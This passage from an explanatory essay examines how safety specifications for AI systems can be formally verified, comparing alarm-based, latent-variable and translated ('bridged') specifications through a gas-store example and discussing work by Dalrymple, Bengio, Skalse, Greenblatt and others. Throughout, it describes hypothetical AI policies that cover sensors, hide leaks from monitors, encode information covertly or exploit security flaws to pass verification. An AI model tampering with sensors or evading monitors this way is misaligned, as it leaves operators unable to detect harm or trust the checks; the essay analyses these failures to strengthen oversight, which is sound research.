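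Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes this channel, but the network may learn another. If an open window hardly affects the bill, training barely penalizes wrong reports about the window, so the network can use "window open" as a code for the left-hand valve. Developers might also let a few unnamed variables past the bottleneck to regain lost accuracy, and the information about leaks can then move into those variables.

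### Comparing the learned model with human ones

At Level 2 of the same list, people test a learned system by checking how much probability it assigns to models written by humans. The operators could write a small model of the store, in which a neglected valve leaks in 30% of shifts, and check the probability the system assigns to it. A very low probability would be a warning that the system had failed to learn something the operators knew, or that the operators were wrong.

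A high answer is less useful than it sounds, because the remaining credence goes to models in which "leak" may not be defined. Suppose the system gives 90% to models that contain the operators' variable, and all of these put the chance of a leak at 0.5% or less under some policy. Nothing bounds the chance of a leak in the other 10%, so the most the operators can prove is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.1045

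or about 10.5%. To prove the 1% limit this way they would need a credence of about 99.5%. A good learner is unlikely to oblige, since it ought to move its credence from a crude human model to a more detailed one. The test would make more sense if it also gave credit to detailed models of which the human model is a sound abstraction.

Natural language offers a looser link. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error, so that each part of a theory corresponds to statements that people can read. They cite a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio for this approach.

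Translating a theory into words and back checks that the two translations agree with each other. If the program translates an open valve as "closed" and then translates "closed" back to an open valve, the theory returns unchanged. The check would catch a variable that can't be clearly expressed in words, but it would miss a variable whose meaning is swapped or a proxy with a consistent name.

Another difficulty with learning the meaning of statements from text is that a written statement may be false. The sentence "there was no leak on Tuesday" in a shift report is evidence that somebody wrote it, but a latent variable for the statement should be true only if there was no leak. Developers can score the model on statements that the records settle. For the others, they have to hope that the model distinguishes what is true from what somebody wrote, which is the same hope Christiano and colleagues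 had for the direct translator.

### A case where a translation must exist

All these bridges would be easier to build if there were some guarantee that the AI's model contained the human concept in the first place. John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents tries to supply one. A latent variable is *natural*, relative to two parts of the observable world, if it meets two conditions:

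- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, the two parts are independent of each other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Suppose a room has 51 gas detectors on the left and 51 on the right. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent given whether gas fills the room. So "gas fills the room" mediates between the two sides. It is also redundant, to a very close approximation, because a majority vote on either side is wrong less than once in a trillion times.

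Now suppose that the operators have a redundant latent *R*, and that the AI's model has a completely different latent *M*, about which they know only that it mediates. In the exact case, *M* must determine *R*. The argument is short:

1. Because *R* is redundant, there is a way to calculate it from the left side and a way to calculate it from the right side, and the two answers always agree.
2. Because *M* mediates, the left and right sides are independent once *M* is fixed, and so are the two answers.
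3. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary. So once *M* is fixed, *R* is fixed too.

This result is strong because a function from *M* to the operators' concept exists whether *M* is the million cubes of gas or fifty uninterpreted coordinates. If *M* and *R* each meet both conditions, each is a function of the other, so the two latents are the same variable under different names.

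The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the function. It requires the operators and the AI to agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the observations into parts. It covers only concepts that leave ample traces in more than one place. Gas that spreads through a room full of detectors leaves such traces, but a slow leak behind one panel may leave a trace on only one instrument, or on none.

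A worse gap for a safety specification is that both conditions depend on the probabilities of the observations, which an AI's policy can change. In the ordinary records, "gas fills the room" and "gas has reached the detectors" always occur together, so the theorem treats them as one variable. If the AI puts bags over all the detectors, gas can fill the room without reaching them. Neither side's readings then reveal the gas, and the translation no longer works.

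### Dalrymple's proposal: audit the ontology and leave the plan to the verifier

Dalrymple suggests that people and AI systems tie the added variables to the ones people wrote while they build the model. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. He admits this is still hard, and says the difficulty lies in "bridging between high-level human concepts and the causal mechanisms in the world".

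AI systems of roughly human ability would do most of the work of turning existing science into formal models, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics, and writing out the relations between one level of description and the next. People could then write a specification in familiar terms, and a chain of explicit relations would connect it to physical events. Dalrymple expects such a chain to hold up because physical phenomena stay the same even as powerful AI changes the world, and because scientific explanations tend to be compact enough for people to understand.

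A far more capable AI would search for a plan, which might be too complicated for anyone to follow. People would only need to check the ontology and the specification, and a formally verified program would check the proof that the plan satisfies them. Dalrymple's reason for this division of labour is that scientific principles and requirements are much simpler than engineering blueprints.

The arrangement also removes one source of deception. People would look at simulated consequences to spot safety properties they had forgotten to write down, but nobody would train the planning AI to win their approval, so its training would not reward plans that merely look good.

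Dalrymple described the machinery in more detail in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he wrote as davidad and now considers largely outdated. AI "modellers" would extend the world model piece by piece, and a version-control system would record which people had reviewed each change. Some modellers would search for errors in the bridges by looking for sequences of events that the model allowed but that people would find very surprising. A separate system would store the specifications. Whenever somebody changed the model's variables, people would have to update every specification that referred to them, much as programmers update their code when other code it depends on changes. So replacing "leak" with a million cubes would at least trigger a review.

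A commenter's summary of the draft uses a well-known test problem among alignment researchers, in which the task is to put on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to their cells but not their molecules. The world model would be a set of models wide enough to contain something close to reality. Each would have several levels, from quantum chemistry at the bottom to strawberries and plates at the top. The theorem to prove is that, in every model in the set, there is a fairly high probability that a policy puts the strawberries on the plate and has no other high-level effect. The hope is that for any dangerous policy, the danger would appear at the top level of at least one model, so no proof would exist.

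That depends on the top level having a variable that can represent the danger. If no model in the set has a variable for the second gas in the store, widening the range of every known variable won't reveal a leak of that gas.

Kolly and Segerie, whose explanation of the plan Dalrymple proofread, raise several problems with the bridges. A sufficient model might need a large part of human knowledge, much of which isn't in a form a computer can use. Simulating even one room molecule by molecule is infeasible, so the model needs a way to determine when a finer level of detail matters. For example, the laws of chemistry matter for a robot carrying out a chemistry experiment, but generally not for one sweeping the floor.

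Their objection about the auditors seems to me the most serious, more because of what it implies about the whole division of labour than because of the reason they give.

Experts in chemistry or biology would have to check the ontology in an unfamiliar mathematical language. Kolly and Segerie report a claim that only three people in the world fully understood one of the theories behind it. If the experts can't read the relations between levels, auditing the ontology instead of the plan only moves the part that nobody understands from the plan to the ontology.

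davidad is more hopeful. He points out that at least three people have reviewed every line of Google's several billion lines of code, and he expects good formal descriptions to be surprisingly short. He also warns that reading a language model's explanation is no substitute for understanding the formal text, since such explanations are often untruthful. The comparison with code is encouraging about the volume of work. It is less so about bridges, because reviewers of code can run it and see what happens, while a wrong relation between "gas concentration" and "danger to a person" may cause no visible error for years.

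Another commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* asks how anyone could specify that AI-powered propaganda must not drive people insane. Checking whether an argument misleads someone seems to require a full account of human values or good reasoning. Dalrymple replies that the world model should stay largely agnostic about how people behave, which gives the AI no detailed model of persuasion to exploit. That may well make manipulation harder to plan, but it doesn't tie the concept of manipulation to variables that people wrote.

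### Where ARIA's programme stands

Dalrymple took these ideas to ARIA, where he led the Safeguarded AI programme until Ammann succeeded him in 2026. The programme had planned to train specialised AI systems to use its modelling tools. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that general AI systems were improving so fast that the money would be better spent on the tools. According to Ammann, the programme cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the toolkit.

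In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed the programme's total funding as £59 million and invited further applications in cybersecurity. Several theory projects had closed, including one on the programme's core representation. Others were still active, including one on a theory of specification languages and one on mathematical structures that could serve as world models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

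The toolkit is still relevant to bridges between levels. Ammann wants a common mathematical foundation in which people can express and combine different kinds of model, such as differential equations and probabilistic graphs, and she compares the ambition to the theory behind modern databases. The tools for auditors are meant to reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme is building languages in which people could state the relations between levels, but it no longer aims to build the chain from quantum chemistry to strawberries.

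Starting with cybersecurity makes the bridging problem much easier. Engineers wrote the software, so its variables already have declared meanings, and a specification such as "this program never reads that part of the memory" needs no theory of the outside world. Ammann cites an existing success, seL4, a formally verified core for operating systems that withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, she says verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Checking consistency can miss a misnamed variable, because two consistent models can share it.

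### People write the state and the AI fills in the rest

People can use learned variables without interpreting them if they write every variable that matters for safety and the AI adds only *nuisance variables*, which affect what the instruments record but not what happens next.

Katz and co-authors (2021) used this approach to verify a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers don't resemble anything a camera would produce, so proving something about all of them is hard and pointless. But only two quantities matter for keeping the aircraft on the runway, its distance *d* from the centre line and its heading *h*. People can write those down, together with equations for how steering changes them.

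A neural network called a generator then learns to draw the picture the camera might record at a given *d* and *h*. It also needs extra inputs *n* for whatever else varies between pictures, such as shadows or tyre marks. With two such inputs, the generator and controller together form a network with four inputs instead of 10,000. For each small range of *d* and *h*, a verifier can work out every steering command that any allowed value of *n* might produce, and then use the equations of motion to find where the aircraft could go. This gives a sound abstraction of the combined model, so if no sequence of these steps takes the aircraft off the runway, the specification holds for every picture the generator can draw.

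Nobody needs to know what *n* means, because *n* does not appear in the specification and the verifier tries every allowed value of *n*. People define *d* and *h* and also supply the labels, which they can get from a positioning system or a simulator that records where the aircraft was when the camera took each training picture.

The arrangement fails if *n* isn't really a nuisance. The formal requirement is

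P(*d*′, *h*′ | *d*, *h*, *n*, steering) = P(*d*′, *h*′ | *d*, *h*, steering)

so that once the position, heading and steering are known, *n* says nothing more about where the aircraft goes. Ice on the runway breaks this, because it changes the picture and also makes the wheels slip. If the generator stores ice in *n*, the equations of motion will be wrong for exactly those pictures. A person has to notice that ice belongs in the state.

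The other weak point is coverage. If the generator never learned to generate images of fog, or of a truck across the centre line, the proof does not cover those scenes. Developers can check how many real pictures the generator can closely reproduce, but only for the pictures they have.

In the gas store, the operators would write "leak" and "valve serviced", and the AI would add variables for the patterns in the sensor's readings. This works rather well against tampering that nobody named. Suppose one allowed value of *n* makes the sensor silent whatever the gas level, as a tarpaulin would. A policy that services the valve only after an alarm will then fail verification, because for that value of *n* it never services the valve. But if the verifier must allow for a sensor that could always be silent, it will reject every policy that relies on the sensor, including some that would have been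 safe.

### Greenblatt and Skalse on where the difficulty lies

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues presented their framework on the forum LessWrong in 2024. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-authored the measurement-tampering datasets, argued with Skalse about whether any of this avoids the hard part of the problem.

Greenblatt divides the task in two. First, people need access to a model's important latent variables, and the model must predict these about as well as the AI they want to check. Second, they need a formal definition of harm in terms of those variables. He thinks the first step is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC illustrated with the example of a vault. Once that is solved, he thinks the second step hardly matters, because people could usually look at the variables and judge the harm themselves.

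Skalse agrees that developers probably have to solve that problem if they train a black box to predict raw sensor data and then try to extract the latents, and he isn't optimistic that they can. But he says there are other approaches.

His first alternative is to train a model to predict the chosen variables directly. If the definition of harm depends on whether there is gas in the room, the model should output that variable. People could then see whether the model predicted harm, even though they couldn't read its inner workings.

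Tying the added variables to ones that people wrote requires training examples with the right answers. Greenblatt replies that one can always train a model on the cases that people can label. The problem arises when the AI acts in ways that people can't label. Skalse assumes that developers have the true latents during training and rely on the model only in situations similar enough to the training data for a statistical guarantee.

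Skalse gives chess as an example. A network can learn the rules far more easily than it can learn to play well, and the developers can estimate how often it gets a rule wrong. A verifier could then check that, under the learned rules, a chess AI can't lose within a certain number of moves. He admits that the chess AI might exploit the remaining errors, but the developers can keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens and shut the system down at the first mismatch.

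In chess, labels are easy to get and always correct, because anyone with a rulebook can check whether a move is legal. Labels for the gas store can also be fairly reliable if the operators run a trial with a precise meter, or release known amounts of gas themselves so that they don't have to infer the leak. For harms where the labels are human opinions, the model learns to predict opinions, and this reply fails to answer Greenblatt's objection. Comparing predictions with events doesn't help either if nobody can observe the events.

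Skalse's second alternative is to build the model by hand, with help from language models. The variables don't need labels for what they mean, because the people who write them decide what they stand for. Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that anyone could build an interpretable model as capable at prediction as the AI it has to check, even with vast amounts of AI labour. If the AI writes software that may contain a secret security hole, and the world model can't distinguish such a hole from safe code, then using the model means either allowing the hole or forbidding all code. Being more cautious doesn't avoid that choice.

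Skalse replies that the model has to predict only the variables in the specification, and only for the outputs that the AI might produce. Greenblatt compares this to a program that predicts only the lower-case version of scientific papers. Such a program needs nearly all the knowledge required to predict the original text. Similarly, a model that predicts only a few variables still needs broad knowledge, because anything in the world may affect them. Greenblatt seems right about broad harms, which have a great many causes. It is less clear that he is right about the taxiing aircraft, because the equations for *d* and *h* stay short however clever the controller is.

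The third alternative is to verify narrow properties. Engineers already prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and that a cryptographic protocol is secure, given some assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Skalse suggests similar proofs that an AI will never copy itself to an outside computer, communicate outside a trusted channel, or tamper with a particular sensor. He adds that with a detailed model of the human body, one might prove that a new drug is safe to swallow, even if the AI that designed it knew many things the model left out. Greenblatt accepts that checks on particular outputs can improve safety, but he doubts that a world model will allow many useful checks that ordinary engineering tools don't already allow, unless the model is very capable.

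The labels come from different places in these examples. People designed the computer and the channel, so they can define "copy" and "communicate" in terms of the machine's parts. Nobody designed the body, so labeling its variables is harder, but doctors can measure liver damage and run trials, then use the results to correct the model. Sensor tampering is broader than the other two computer properties. It concerns the link between the gas and the reading, so its definition needs a variable for the gas.

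## What does a proof guarantee under each kind of specification?

Suppose the gas store's operators have chosen a specification, and a verifier has approved the AI's policy. They now have a proof that under this policy, violations of the specification happen in at most 0.1% of shifts in the model. But they want to know whether anyone in the store is likely to breathe gas.

Whichever variables the specification uses, a proof is reliable only if the verifier works correctly, the AI runs the policy that the verifier checked, and the model does not understate the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that accounts for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the policy satisfies the specification for *n* steps, then the real system satisfies it with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, this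 lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Because the guarantee is stronger for shorter deployments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could shut down or enter a safe mode after a fixed period unless someone verifies it again.

The choice of variables affects how anyone could estimate ε. The operators can compare the model's predictions about alarms with the alarm log and count the mismatches, but they have no log of leaks. Each kind of specification also needs a premise of its own:

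- An alarm limit needs leaks to set off the alarm, whatever the AI does.
- A limit on a latent variable needs that variable to stand for real leaks. This is easy to accept if people wrote the variable, and much harder if an AI added it.
- A limit that uses a bridge needs the bridge to recognise nearly all real leaks.

### An error budget for a bridge

Let *H* mean that gas really leaks during a shift. Let *B* mean that the bridge translates the state of the AI's model as a leak. Every real leak is either one that the bridge recognises or one that it misses, so

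P(*H*) = P(*H* and *B*) + P(*H* and not *B*) ≤ P(*B*) + P(*H* and not *B*)

The proof limits P(*B*). It can't limit the missed harm, P(*H* and not *B*), because that depends on how the model relates to the real store, so the operators have to estimate it by testing. False alarms don't appear in the budget, since they make the AI less useful but no more dangerous.

Suppose the operators have fitted a better valve, which leaks in only 0.1% of shifts if the AI services it, and the verifier proves that P(*B*) is at most 0.1%. The operators then run 3,000 test shifts with a precise gas meter and find no leak that the bridge missed. If the probability of missed harm were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. So they can say with 95% confidence that missed harm is at most 0.1%, and

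P(*H*) ≤ 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%

This holds if normal operation resembles the tests and the model is accurate. If the model might understate P(*B*) by some amount, the operators have to add that amount to the total. With three shifts a day, 0.2% still allows about two leaks a year.

A better proof could reduce the total to 0.1% at best, by showing that P(*B*) is zero. Reducing the missed harm to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean test shifts.

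The clean result is also weaker evidence for the bridge than it looks. With a valve that leaks in 0.1% of shifts, 3,000 shifts contain only about three leaks, so the bridge may have recognised just three. The operators would learn more by releasing gas on purpose. If the bridge recognises 300 staged leaks out of 300, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of leaks like those. Then

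P(*H*) ≤ P(*B*) / 0.99

which is about 0.101%. This is the earlier bound for the alarm, with the bridge in its place, and it has the same weakness. The staged leaks have to resemble the leaks that the AI's policy will produce, including anything the AI does to the sensor.

### Searching for policies with a low score

Suppose that *B* actually tracks gas at the sensor's inlet, and that the sensor was uncovered in every test. A policy that neglects the valve and covers the sensor has a P(*B*) of 0, so it passes verification. Its missed harm is 30%. The inequality still holds, since P(*H*) is at most 0 + 30%, but the operators' 0.1% figure for missed harm came from a different policy.

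Rearranging the inequality shows why a search makes this worse:

P(*H* and not *B*) ≥ P(*H*) − P(*B*)

For a given leak rate, lowering P(*B*) raises the minimum amount of missed harm. A search for a low P(*B*) may find policies that prevent leaks or policies that hide them from the bridge, and the score does not distinguish the two.

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that the optimisation can stop once it does. An AI that only has to meet a limit of 0.1% gains nothing by lowering P(*B*) from 0.05% to 0. This helps, but engineers who discard every policy above the limit are still selecting for a low P(*B*).

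The operators could run new tests on the policy they have chosen. If it leaks in 30% of shifts, testing it for ten shifts with the precise meter has a 97% chance of revealing at least one leak. This is an easy and effective check for a small gas leak in an empty room, but it is no use for a harm so serious that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

### A cautious bound over many theories

So far the operators have relied on a single model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a system that keeps many candidate models, called theories, and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Harm is a variable *H* that is either 0 or 1, and each theory gives its own probability that a proposed action will lead to *H* = 1. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

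They compare the theories to a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. The committee's average estimate of the risk may be too low if the correct member is in a minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, but it may come from a member whose theory is barely credible. The bound therefore accounts for how plausible each theory is.

In the simplest case, every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. The theories form a finite or countable list, each predicts a different distribution, and the true theory has a prior probability above zero. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one and remains so. The "cautious" theory is the one with the highest value of

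P(theory | data) × P(*H* = 1 | theory, action)

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the cautious theory gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true theory does. This is because the cautious theory is defined as the one with the highest product of its own probability and the probability of harm it gives, and by then it can't be more probable than the true theory.

In the gas store, suppose the true theory is that a serviced valve leaks in 0.1% of shifts, and a rival theory is that a hidden flaw makes it leak in 30%. If the rival has a probability of 1%, the product of its probability and its leak rate is 0.003. The true theory's product is about 0.001, so the bound on harm is the rival's leak rate, 30%. Once the rival's probability falls to 0.1%, its product is 0.0003, and the bound drops to the true theory's leak rate, 0.1%. The theorem doesn't give the amount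 of data needed for this.

An AI's observations usually aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never become the most probable, but it is unlikely to become very improbable. For any δ, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues use this to choose which theories to consult:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
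2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the result bounds the true probability of harm at all times and for every action. For example, if δ is 5% and the true theory has a prior probability of 1%, α must be below 0.05%. Nobody knows the true theory's prior probability, because nobody knows which theory is true, so choosing α takes some judgment.

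They tested these bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. The agent favours arms with high expected payouts, which are also the dangerous ones. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls, the guardrail based on the general result blocked almost everything when α was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates.

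Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion over 25 pulls would be about 93%. The gas store's operators face the same problem when they turn a per-shift limit into a claim about a year.

### Does "harm" mean the same thing in every theory?

In the slot machine experiment, *H* means the same thing in every theory, because an explosion is defined as a payout above the threshold and the agent sees every payout. In the gas store, *H* could mean gas in the room in one theory and an alarm in the log in another. The two theories' probabilities of "harm" would then refer to different events and could not be directly compared.

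The inequality can still hold if one of the false theories gives *H* the wrong meaning, because it only requires the true theory to be among those consulted. But if *H* stands for an alarm in the theory that the system treats as true, the inequality limits alarms.

Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories that illustrate this. In one, *H* is 1 when harm occurs, and in the other, *H* is 1 when someone or something records harm. While the recording works, the theories make the same predictions, so data don't change their relative probabilities. Once the recording fails, data increase the relative probability of the theory about records.

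If the AI neglects the valve and covers the sensor, a theory that equates the log with real leaks predicts silence in about 70% of shifts, while the theory about records predicts silence every time. If the two theories start out equally probable, twenty silent shifts make the first less than a thousandth as probable as the second. A theory with separate variables for the leak and the record would not lose probability in this way, but the log could never make it more probable than the theory about records.

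With a low enough α, the system very likely consults both theories until the recording first fails. If tampering with the record also counts as harmful under the theory about real harm, the guardrail has a chance to block the first attempt.

Two theories can describe the same events and fit the same log but have different implications for whether the AI harmed anyone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts causal definitions, in which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, with counterfactual ones, in which it harms them if they would have been better off without it. Both depend on a causal model, and, as with the leak from the neglected valve, no log shows what would have happened otherwise.

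In a later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate claims from facts before training begins. A shift report enters the data only as a claim, and the system has to estimate the probability of the latent statement "there was no leak". But they say that a latent statement's wording can't fix its meaning by itself, so the broader pattern of evidence has to. They give requirements for this step but not a finished algorithm. Their guarantee is also relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so it can't distinguish gas in the room from gas at the inlet unless the data can.

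### Monitoring after deployment

Once the AI is running, operators can check an alarm limit by counting alarms. If the limit is 0.1% of shifts and the alarm sounds in ten of 1,000 shifts, something is wrong with the model, the policy or the sensor. They can't count leaks this way, so a monitor for a leak limit has to estimate them.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an aircraft that has to keep a minimum distance from vehicles on the runway. The specification refers to the vehicles' true positions, but the monitor has only position estimates from the aircraft's cameras. Skurka and colleagues define an ideal monitor as one that calculates the risk of a violation in the next few steps for each course of events that fits the observations so far, then averages these risks, weighted by each course's probability.

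Even this ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular landing. It also needs exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have, so Skurka and colleagues learn a range for each one and use the worst values in the ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the resulting monitor never reports less risk than the ideal one. With the earlier range of 25% to 35% for a neglected valve, a cautious monitor would report a 0.54% probability of a leak after a silent shift with the sensor uncovered. If the model also allows for a covered sensor, silence may not be evidence against a leak, and the monitor has to report 35% after every silent shift, which operators would soon learn to ignore.

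Estimating latent states can also take a lot of computation. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, found that tracking every possible state can require exponentially growing memory when a model combines probabilities with choices that have no known probability. They developed a more practical method, and Skurka and colleagues adapted it to models with ranges. But the adapted method still assumes that engineers know the state variables in advance and can train on runs with known states. Those assumptions don't hold for an AI-added variable with no agreed meaning.

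Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the world model as well, and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the model. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a backup that can bring it safely to a stop, because cutting the power to its controls on a motorway would be dangerous. Such a monitor can only react to errors that affect the records. With the better valve, a working alarm should sound in about 0.099% of shifts. If the AI covers the sensor and neglects the valve, it takes about 3,000 silent shifts before the chance of so long a silence with a working alarm and the better valve falls below 5%. By then there would have been about 900 leaks.

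Spot checks would find the problem sooner. If a technician brings a portable meter on a randomly chosen 1% of shifts, and the AI can't predict which, the technician will detect the first leak after about 330 shifts on average. About 100 leaks will have happened by then, so the operators may want to check more often. The checks also give them a direct estimate of missed harm under the policy actually running.

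### What happens when the AI changes its variables?

Delgrange envisages agents that keep refining their world model as they interact with their environment, with verification alongside learning. A proof about the old model does not cover the new one, so each refinement requires a new proof. If the specification is an alarm limit, a new proof may be enough, because the alarm log means the same thing however the AI reorganises its model, unless somebody changes the alarm.

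A limit on *z* needs more care. If the new model has no variable called *z*, the verifier will report an error and somebody will have to rewrite the specification. It is more dangerous if the new model keeps *z* but uses it to track gas at the inlet instead of in the room, because the formula looks the same and the verifier may well accept it. Wang and colleagues warn that errors in a world model can persist through updates, so the operators can't rely on further training to correct the mistake.

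If the specification uses a bridge, the operators can keep the word "leak" in it, but they need a new bridge and new evidence that it works. They can easily rerun old test cases if they have stored the records and the true answers, but those cases are weaker evidence if the AI has since trained on them. Repeated testing also gives bad bridges more chances to pass. A bridge with 0.1% missed harm passes a fresh set of 3,000 test shifts about 5% of the time, so if an AI proposes fourteen such bridges, the chance that at least one passes is slightly above 50%.

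A specification may need revision even if none of its own variables have changed, because the world model may gain a new concept, as Kolly and Segerie point out. Once the gas store's model has a variable for the second gas, a limit that mentions only the first is still a valid formula, but it no longer covers everything the operators know to be dangerous.

### Are such models and proofs feasible?

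A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post describes a seemingly simple goal, a screen that shows which Python program is running on a computer. An AI might exploit an unknown security flaw to make the screen show the wrong program. The commenter asks whether the world model would have to include every unknown flaw, whether the whole computer would need formal verification, or whether the model could return "maybe" whenever the AI does something unfamiliar.

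A specification over the screen's contents avoids these questions but would miss the attack. One over the running program could catch it only if the model handles unknown flaws in one of those ways. Feasibility is therefore most doubtful for the specifications that would be most useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a verifier can account for the model's uncertainty, and that any approach to safety depends on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is reasonable as a claim about prediction, but it doesn't show that the models will have the right variables, or that anyone will know what the variables added by AI refer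 to.

People are especially hard to model. If the model leaves their behaviour unspecified, as Dalrymple proposes, the verifier has to check everything they might do, which can make some specifications impossible to satisfy. For example, a customer might open the valve, so no policy could meet a limit on all leaks. The operators could instead apply the limit only to leaks that the AI causes, but then the verifier would need a causal definition of harm.

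According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple hopes to avoid much of the difficulty of defining harm by using boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. Formally, such a boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside, so that once you know its state, knowing the outside gives you no more information about the inside. A requirement to respect such boundaries could cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the body. People would still have to specify which crossings count as violations, because breathing in fresh air crosses the boundary just as breathing in toxic gas does. Dalrymple is optimistic that requirements like these could keep a system safe for a few weeks while people look for something better. Kolly and Segerie think it could be risky to rely on them for decades.

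### The three kinds of specification compared

| | Observation-based | Latent-based | Bridged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Alarm in at most 0.1% of shifts | *z* = 1 in at most 0.1% of shifts | "Leak", translated from the AI's variables, in at most 0.1% of shifts |
| **What the proof limits** | Recorded harm, in the model | The model's own variable | Harm as the bridge defines it, in the model |
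| **Extra premise** | Harm shows up in the record under every policy the AI could follow | The variable stands for the real harm | The bridge misses little harm under the policy in use |
| **Evidence for that premise** | Tests of the instrument, including attempts to defeat it | A clear definition if people wrote the variable, or interventions if an AI added it | Cases with known answers, plus fresh tests of the chosen policy |
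| **Characteristic failure** | The AI hides the harm from the instrument | The variable stands for something else | A search finds policies whose harm the bridge misses |
| **Monitoring in use** | Count violations directly | Estimate violations from the records | Estimate violations and spot-check the bridge |
| **After the AI changes its variables** | Repeat the proof | Check or rewrite the specification, then repeat the proof | Rebuild and retest the bridge, then repeat the proof |
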